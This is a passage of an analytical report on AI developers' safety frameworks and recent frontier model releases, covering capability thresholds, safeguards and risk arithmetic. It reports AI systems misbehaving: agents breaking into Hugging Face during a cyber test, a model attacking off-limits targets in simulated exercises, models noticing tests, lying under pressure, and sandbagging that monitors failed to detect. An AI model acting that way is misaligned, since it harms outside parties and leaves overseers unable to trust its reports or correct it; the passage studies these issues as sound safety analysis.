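- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to stop it.

None of these criteria concerns how likely the harm is. A risk counts as plausible if someone can describe a path to it. Elsewhere, the framework uses "plausible" to describe likelihood, requiring OpenAI to test any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold.

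Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks that use them, known as zero-day exploits. (Hardened systems have extra defences against attack.) A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

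If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of suitable safeguards for High but none for Critical.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a given level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs the test results along with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

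### The precaution in biology

OpenAI had taken precautions against an unproven capability before. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards and more testing. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer for its user, as High in biology and turned on the safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

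More than a year later the question was still open. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes Astra as "precautionarily treated as High" in biology on the strength of four tests:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
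| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds are based on the performance of human experts. Astra passes two of them on its raw scores and three if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because safety training makes a model decline questions it could answer, though the model may also decline some it would have got wrong. OpenAI says that studies of how much a model helps people in a real laboratory could still change its conclusion.

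OpenAI can accept this doubt because the High level mainly adds safeguards to releases that go ahead anyway. When the burden of a precaution is small compared with the harm it could prevent, even a small probability of that harm justifies it. A Critical finding is much more disruptive because it can stop development.

### From pause to release

OpenAI's models had been getting better at hacking quickly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, scores on one type of hacking exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for another OpenAI model that November. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

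In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. The pause was unrelated to any capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. The second pause followed, and covered only internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported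 that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

It is not clear whether the framework required more than this. The instruction to halt development applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI had found only that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI's framework has no rule-out test like the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy. Its instructions are to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to add controls during development when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical. Even a full halt would end once OpenAI had specified the right safeguards, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publish that specification.

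On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because it wanted more evidence of alignment first. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.) OpenAI also described new monitoring of training and testing, which used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. When the monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a rule-out test with a deadline, and it is much more precise than the rule for halting a whole model.

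In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which Constantin (2026) reported as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI planned to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together and to take better account of what future models can do. In April 2025, it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But it judged Astra by the April 2025 version, which its *Path to Astra* of 1 September still linked to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal duties, supplements the Preparedness Framework.

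OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

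OpenAI therefore became more certain that Astra was dangerous while it was deciding to allow more use of it. This is consistent with the framework, where the capability level determines which safeguards a model needs and the remaining risk determines whether OpenAI may release it. But it means the case for release rests entirely on the safeguards.

### How strong was the evidence for Critical?

The most direct evidence came from two trials in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and supervised without offering any ideas. In the first, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the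 other trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, reported weaker results against the best-defended targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

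These findings are compatible, because the targets differed and "fully hardened" may be stricter than "hardened". Still, the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two. In its written account of the cyber tests, OpenAI mentions no indicative threshold for Critical that would settle how many are enough. Its conclusion is a cautious judgement, and it is easy to defend because OpenAI treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do. By 1 September the label was also much less of a burden than it would have been on 7 August, because OpenAI had already built most of the safeguards that a Critical model needs.

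### What the published numbers measure

OpenAI published many figures about Astra in the first days of September, covering what the model can do, how well it resists misuse, and whether it oversteps its instructions.

| Subject | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | ExploitBench: building attacks on 41 known flaws | 100% |
| Ability | Building attacks on 20 more recent flaws | Much higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol; found two unknown flaws |
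| Resistance to misuse | Refusing disallowed cyber requests | 91.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 59%) |
| Unauthorised actions | Attacking off-limits systems during very hard tasks | 0% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4%) |
| Unauthorised actions | Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 (GPT-5.6 Sol: 73) |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is limited evidence of Astra's skill. All the flaws are in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and they were public, so they may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled. To address this problem, OpenAI built the second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Success on that test is better evidence of skill, but only with one piece of software.

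The refusal rate comes from a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on them, so the gap between its 59% and Astra's 91.5% probably exaggerates the improvement. However, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the public version, so the complete system should block more than 91.5%. The sampling error is modest, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra. It is less certain how well the prompts represent real attackers, who can choose their methods and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may get an account banned, but the example shows why a per-prompt refusal rate is a poor guide to a determined attacker's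 chance of success.

None of these figures is a probability of harm. To get from the refusal rate to such a probability, OpenAI would need at least two more quantities. For misuse alone, a simple model is

expected severe harms per year = N × b × h,

where N is the number of serious attempts at misuse in a year, b is the share that get past the safeguards, and h is the share of those that lead to severe harm which would not have happened without the model. Suppose that b is 10%. With 50 attempts a year and an h of 1%, the expected number is 0.05, or a chance of about 5% a year. With five attempts and an h of 0.1%, the chance is 0.05%. These invented cases differ a hundredfold although the safeguards perform identically in both. The published tests bear on b and, less directly, on h. They contain no information about N.

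OpenAI wrote threat scenarios for this purpose. They include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each one, the company assessed uplift, meaning whether Astra reduces the skill, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. It published no likelihood for any of the three.

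### Why OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient

Two decisions, based on different kinds of evidence, ended the pause. Internal work could resume once it met the new security requirements. This standard is fairly clear, because someone with access can check whether a system is isolated from the internet or whether a monitor is running, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's statement that it was met. Public release required a broader judgement that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI summarised in the system card, and OpenAI's leadership agreed with the recommendation.

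OpenAI argues that several layers of protection would have to fail together. Astra refuses most harmful requests, classifiers block many of the answers that get through, and only vetted users can turn on the advanced cyber functions. OpenAI searched for new ways around the safeguards and addressed those it found. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. Other monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it.

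Well before Astra, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The objection is stronger for Critical, because the framework gives no example safeguards for that level. The framework requires OpenAI to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and a level it must reach. The system card reports many measurements but not the required levels, so readers cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% passed comfortably, passed narrowly or did not matter.

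Many of the results instead compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model can be safer per request than its predecessor and still pose more risk overall. The share of cyber prompts that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. If a successful misuse of Astra can do more than five times as much damage as one of Sol, the expected damage rises despite the better refusals. That is quite possible, since Sol was rated High and Astra is rated Critical.

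Outside testers also qualified the evidence on alignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much of this behaviour was due to the model suspecting a simulation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

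OpenAI disclosed that its monitors can miss deliberate underperformance. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is better at controlling what it writes. In one experiment, OpenAI told the model to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of the company's production monitoring caught almost none of this. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

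OpenAI decided that Astra had not reached Critical in biology because it scored below the indicative thresholds on four tests. Low scores can rule out a capability only if the model performed as well as it could. Astra underperformed in the experiment because OpenAI told it to, which is no evidence that it did so elsewhere. But OpenAI's confidence in the biology result now depends partly on its confidence in the model's alignment.

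OpenAI released Astra despite the weaker monitoring because the model respected safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's tests. The company said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

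## Google DeepMind: capability levels, alert thresholds and Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July. In October, Google used the framework's categories to assess a new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

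Google combines scenarios and probabilities more closely than Anthropic or OpenAI does. It starts from scenarios, defines several of its thresholds by expected harm (which depends on probabilities), and then decides on a release by judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Critical and tracked levels

Google calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower and concern harm that is "significant" but not severe.

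| Area | Tracked level | Critical level | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattack | None | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | None | Can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
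| AI research: acceleration | See next row | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research: automation | For AI research and misalignment together: understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

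The security levels come from a scale by RAND, a research organisation, and describe how well a developer protects a model's weights. Google added the "2+" level, which covers insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. For cyberattacks, Google argues that even higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because defenders can use AI too.

The acceleration level is unusual because a model reaches it only after people have used that model to speed up AI progress. By then, some of the effect the threshold is meant to guard against has already happened.

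The definition of the tracked level for misalignment includes a rule-out test. The definitions of the other levels do not, so the same amount of doubt can put a model over the misalignment threshold but not over another.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

The framework has five stages:

1. Risk identification: Google decides which risks could be significant or severe, and writes scenarios for them.
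2. Inherent risk assessment: it tests how close the model is to each level, ignoring safeguards. The central tests, called early warning evaluations, target the abilities in the scenarios.
3. Risk mitigation: it applies safeguards against misuse or misaligned behaviour, and protects the weights.
4. Residual risk assessment: it estimates how much risk the safeguards leave. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a written argument that the risk is acceptable.
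5. Risk acceptance: it decides whether development or release may go ahead.

Google does the full capability assessment before a new model's first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is better in ways that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. It can also skip the assessment for small private releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a critical level.

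At the last stage, a model that has reached no capability level is acceptable without further argument. Before externally releasing a model that has reached a level for misuse, Google must judge that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable and that the weights are secure enough. For internal use and further development, only the security of the weights must be sufficient. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, halts development at the Critical level.

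The acceptance rules cover models that have reached a level and models that have not, but they include no rule for a model that may have reached one, which was Astra's position in August 2026. A cautious reader would apply the stricter rule when in doubt, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required, but Google's text does not specify whether to do so for the critical levels.

The framework also leaves unclear who decides, assigning the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considered the new version an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security. However, frontierrisk called the governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

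### What "expected harm" would require

Three of the critical levels depend on "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over the outcomes. A footnote says that "additional" means relative to a world without generative AI. For a single kind of attack, the quantity is

additional expected harm = N₁ × s₁ × L₁ − N₀ × s₀ × L₀,

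where N is the number of serious attempts per year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss from a success. The subscript 1 means with the model, and 0 means without generative AI. Google would need all six quantities for each scenario, and would then have to add up the scenarios without counting the same attack twice.

Suppose that without generative AI there are two serious attempts at a biological attack per year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a success kills 50,000 people. Expected deaths are then 100 per year. With the model, there are three attempts per year, each with a 0.4% chance of success, so expected deaths rise by 500 to 600 per year.

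Whether this invented model has reached the critical level depends on what "at severe scale" describes. If it describes the additional expected harm, the answer depends on whether 500 deaths a year is severe, which would fall short of OpenAI's "thousands of deaths". If it describes the attack, 50,000 deaths is clearly severe, and the model has added to the expected harm from such attacks. On that reading, even a tiny increase in probability would count unless there were a minimum. The framework gives neither a figure for "severe" nor a minimum increase.

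Google does not put numbers on the terms of this formula in the framework either, but it has made narrower estimates for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (November 2025) describes how its staff studied several high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and then asked how far foreseeable advances in AI could reduce those costs.

This is a good way to find out which abilities matter. If an attack has three steps that cost $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000, a model that halves the cost of the most expensive step reduces the total by 30%, while one that cuts the cost of the cheapest step by 90% reduces it by only 9%, even if it does very well on a test of that step.

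To estimate the expected harm from a lower cost, someone still has to estimate how attackers would respond and how much damage they would do, and testing the model cannot provide either estimate. A 30% saving might lead to many more attacks if lack of money is what holds attackers back, but it might lead to no additional attacks if they lack a motive or fear retaliation.

Google DeepMind chooses the scenarios by judging what is plausible. In the same report, it said it would keep looking for further paths to harm where its models "could plausibly provide meaningful uplift". The critical level for CBRN weapons counts only harm in "reference scenarios", so it leaves out harm from any path that nobody has thought of.

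In practice, Google tests for abilities and uses expert judgement to decide whether they amount to additional expected harm. Experts can use the probabilistic definition to guide that judgement. Under it, a model should count as critical if it modestly helps attackers with a step that stops most of them, but not if it gives excellent advice only to people who would never act on it. Without estimates, though, two experts who agree on the test results can still disagree about whether the model has reached the level.

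### How close is too close?

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risks are still acceptable, Google may instead move the alert threshold.

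An earlier warning is useful because safeguards take time to build. With an alert threshold, a developer can also notice trouble before people start to dispute whether a model is already dangerous.

The distance between the two thresholds has to cover testing errors and improvements between assessments. Suppose a model reaches the critical level at a true score of 80, and test results have a standard error of 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and Google has no other evidence, there is about a 16% chance that a model scoring 75 has a true score of 80 or above. At a score of 70, the chance is about 2%.

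Which of these scores is too close depends on how Google would respond. Under the earlier cut-offs, safeguards start at a 0.5% chance of the capability and a pause at 50%, which correspond here to scores of about 67 and 80. If later versions could gain another 12 points before Google ran another full assessment, it would need to start on safeguards at about 55. That is far below 80, whereas the framework describes alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than critical levels. Google says it may adjust the thresholds or test more often if progress makes the margin too small, but it gives no formula for the margin.

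The cybersecurity results show another limit, which is that a model can become more capable without reaching a new threshold. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents, reproduces a passage from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026). In it, Google DeepMind wrote that the model had stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro, but that both models had reached the alert threshold and neither had reached the critical level. Google DeepMind said it would continue to apply safeguards.

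So the alert gave the same result for two models of different ability. Once one model has crossed the threshold, a later crossing doesn't show how close the new model is to the critical level. A series of alerts at fixed distances from that level would help, as would a published estimate of the chance that the next model will reach it. Cybersecurity has no tracked level either, so the alert threshold is the only formal step before the critical level.

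Letting Google move the threshold is reasonable because a test can turn out to be too easy, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by deciding that the warning came too early. Koessler and colleagues wanted limits set in advance to prevent this kind of adjustment. A change would be easier to trust if Google published the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for moving it.

### Releasing Gemini 4 Argon

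Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. The company at first withheld it from the public to prevent misuse by hackers, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Only vetted security experts in the Fairwind Program could use it.

Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these experts received the model without its usual cyber guardrails. Those guardrails block requests to find flaws and test attacks, but defenders need to do both. According to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide.

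Giving a small group access without guardrails can still be safer than a public release with them. The formula used for Astra is N × b × h, where N is the number of attempts at misuse, b is the share that get past the safeguards, and h is the share of those that cause severe harm. Suppose a public release leads to 50 attempts a year and the safeguards let 10% through. The total is then 5 × h. For 500 vetted users with no guardrails, b is 1. If each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing an account to someone who does, N is 0.05 and the total is 0.05 × h, a hundredth of the public figure. But if that chance is 1%, the two releases are equally risky. The argument for limited access therefore depends on how well Google vets these users and protects their accounts.

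Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that when Google announced the model, it planned to extend access to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, but gave no date for a general launch. The launch came on 13 October, less than two weeks after the announcement. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) lists developers, businesses and subscribers to two of Google's paid plans among those who got access. Google also extended the Fairwind Program to hundreds more partners.

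### What the Argon assessment covers

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the order of the framework. For biology and the other CBRN risks, Google describes threat models, then assesses Argon against the critical and tracked levels. It also considers whether Argon recognised tests or deliberately underperformed on them, a problem OpenAI also faced with Astra. For cybersecurity, Google assesses Argon against the critical level only. Independent testers examined Argon in both areas.

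Google then tests the safeguards in two ways. Coverage evaluations check whether the safeguards respond to the full range of requests they are meant to catch. Adversarial robustness tests measure how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them, and account for how severe a successful jailbreak would be. Safeguards can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, they might block every obvious request for help with a toxin but miss one disguised as fiction.

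In the report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. In the same month, the company reported that its software engineers submitted over 35% more AI-written code when using Argon, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*.

Those findings are compatible. If coding took up 30% of the time in a research project and became 35% faster, the whole project would be only about 8% faster. But the acceleration level refers to progress "substantially" faster than in the past, and Google does not quantify "substantially". As more parts of the work speed up, Google will have to decide how large an overall gain is substantial.

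### Is the conclusion a probability?

The framework states its standard for releasing a model that has reached a capability level in terms of probability. The safeguards are adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the release to an acceptable amount. Google doesn't say what increase is acceptable. To decide, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do.

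These are sensible inputs for estimating risk, and the first three correspond roughly to terms in the formula above, but Google does not have to combine them into an estimate. According to the framework, assessments will often be partly subjective, and safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Google uses the scenarios to decide what to test, and it decides whether to release a model mainly by judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

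Google defines the critical level for misuse relative to a world without generative AI, but it may judge a release relative to a world that already has its competitors' models. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without generative AI, and one company's model raises it to 2%. A second company's equally capable model might raise it only to 2.1%, because most attackers could already use the first. If one extra percentage point is enough to reach the critical level, the second model has reached it, even though releasing it adds only 0.1 percentage points.

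That reasoning is correct for the second company's decision on its own. But if the first company then uses the same reasoning to justify keeping its own model available, neither company is responsible for most of the increase, and the chance of an attack stays at about twice its original level. Google acknowledges part of this problem, writing that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them. A limit on total risk would have to apply to all the companies together, which no single developer's framework can do.

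## Meta and xAI: threat scenarios and numeric test limits

In 2025 Meta, which develops the Muse Spark models, described catastrophes and asked whether a model would make them possible. xAI, which develops the Grok models, instead set maximum scores on two tests. When the companies rewrote their policies in 2026, Meta added limits on test scores and xAI removed its limits.

### From outcome to scenario

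Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of a policy from February 2025. Its thresholds are still based on outcomes, which fall into three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For each threat scenario, Meta lists the abilities a model would need and tests for them.

An outcome must meet four criteria, which closely resemble OpenAI's but omit "measurable". Meta considers an outcome "plausible" if someone can describe a causal path to it and define a scenario along that path that Meta can simulate. This ties the policy to what Meta can test, but it leaves out any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate. Loss of control is hard to simulate, so for that risk Meta aims to prevent the loss of its ability to evaluate models before deployment or monitor them in use, and does not describe the final catastrophe.

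Meta then rates each model's risk before safeguards are applied. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario. It is "critical" if continuing to develop it could do so, or if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. The critical level also covers new catastrophic risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound".

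### One scenario, from test to release

Meta's Cyber 1 outcome is a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the scenario, a model helps attackers break into the network of an organisation with typical security, gain greater privileges, move between machines and extract data, for example to hold the organisation to ransom. The attack costs much less or takes much less time than it would without frontier AI.

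Meta tests a model's hacking ability in two stages. The first uses simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target. If a model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, with ten tries at each, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until the second stage is complete. The second stage uses realistic attacks on networks of several machines. To be rated high at this stage, a model must show "reliable and consistent success". Meta gives the example of finishing at least one difficult network challenge within ten tries without setting off standard alarms.

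Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states that a version of the new model without refusal training solved 97.0% of the puzzles within ten tries. This version finished only one of ten network scenarios, and did so once in 20 attempts, but it got a foothold in six and reached the later stages of the attack in four. Its predecessor got a foothold in three and went no further.

A single success in 20 attempts neither clearly meets nor clearly fails a ten-try criterion, because a random ten of those attempts would have an even chance of missing the success. Meta concluded from its cyber tests as a whole that it could not rule out high risk, so it treated the model as high risk, added safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model.

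The last judgement is the hardest to check. "Moderate or lower" means the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Meta's evidence includes a test with 254 requests for help with severe cyberattacks, in which an automated attacker kept rewriting its prompts. With all the reported defences on, the attacker got at least one forbidden answer out of three for 3.9% of the requests. That rate is low, but Meta does not say what rate would be too high for this scenario. Meta also relies on monitoring that it describes only in general terms, to avoid helping attackers.

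The scenario does make the capability results easier to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) credits this kind of threshold with linking models to ultimate harms. Meta's tests follow the stages of an attack, so they show where a model gets stuck and whether a later model gets closer to the harm. An overall score on hacking puzzles could not show this, and the best models now score close to the maximum on them.

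### How much depended on "uniquely"

Meta's 2025 framework based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The 2026 version made "substantially contribute" the main standard. Meta now defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and a substantially contributing one as "a material factor".

The difference is large for models that make an existing path easier. Suppose five groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 2% chance of success, and a model raises that chance to 10%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, which multiplies the expected harm by five. But on a strict reading, the model does not uniquely enable the attack, because every group could have succeeded without it.

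Another gap is that Meta could have pointed to competitors' models to argue that Muse Spark 1.1 uniquely enabled nothing. On the same ten network scenarios, Meta lists success rates per attempt of 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, against 0.5% for Muse Spark 1.1. An attacker who can get around the safeguards on either of those models has little need for Meta's.

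*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that Meta also had a commitment for models that give "significant uplift", but calls that commitment very high-level and the bar for cyber outcomes very high.

The phrase "substantially contribute" closes most of the gap, but it needs a baseline. In its cyber scenarios, Meta compares the cost of an attack with what is feasible without frontier AI. But it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who already have the internet "and existing AI models". As with Google's two baselines, a model that only matches its rivals may contribute a great deal by the first comparison and nothing by the second. Meta should say which comparison decides the rating.

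Meta changed the consequences of a high or critical rating along with the standard. In 2025 the measure for a critical model was "Stop" and for a high one "Do not release". They are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". More models will receive these ratings, but the ratings will restrict Meta less. This is reasonable when the response is to add safeguards, because a less burdensome response justifies a lower threshold. It is less reassuring at the critical level, where Meta may continue development once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". That judgement was hard to check for Muse Spark 1.1.

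### xAI's two limits

xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025 and kept its two limits in the version of 30 December, the *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). Each limit was a "risk acceptance criterion" for deployment.

The first concerned biological and chemical weapons. xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build an internal set of harmless and restricted questions. The restricted questions covered topics such as acquiring dangerous pathogens and getting around controls on laboratory supplies, and a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of them.

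The second was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), testers give the model a reason to lie and separately find out what it believes. The model counts as lying if its beliefs are consistent and its answer contradicts them. On xAI's modified version of the test, Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 27%.

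This scoring separates lies from honest mistakes, but it doesn't count any answer as a lie if the model has no consistent belief on the question. If a model had consistent beliefs on half the questions and lied about 90% of those, its dishonesty rate would be 45%, and it would pass.

A model over either limit should not have been deployed, at least on the plain wording. But xAI left itself room in the December text, which allowed that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Even before that, xAI had written that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, posed no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the limit had no exception for intended use.

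The same post calls both limits nearly meaningless as evidence of safety, and a republished version adds that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That is slightly overstated, since people can hardly oversee a model that routinely lies to them. But an average over many questions is a poor measure of rare, deliberate deception, because a model that lied only to hide sabotage could score close to zero.

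Still, the critic could catch the discrepancy only because xAI had published a number and a rule. Anyone with access to a Grok model can run MASK and compare the result with 50%, but no such comparison is possible with a phrase like "acceptable risk". The other limit was much harder to check because its questions were internal.

### Twenty attempts at a 5% limit

At an answer rate of 5%, by the same calculation as for Astra's refusal rate, the chance of at least one answer in 20 independent attempts is

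1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be under about 0.26%, roughly a twentieth of xAI's limit.

Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the 64% figure. A request that a filter blocks once will probably be blocked again, which lowers the figure. In the extreme case, where 5% of requests always get an answer and the rest never do, somebody who repeats one randomly chosen request 20 times has only a 5% chance of success.

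Meta's capability tests show how strong this effect can be. On 40 short hacking challenges, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 67.0% of single attempts. Within 20 tries, it solved 82.5% of the challenges, and the rest were too hard for it. If every attempt had had an independent 67% chance of success, the model would almost certainly have solved all 40.

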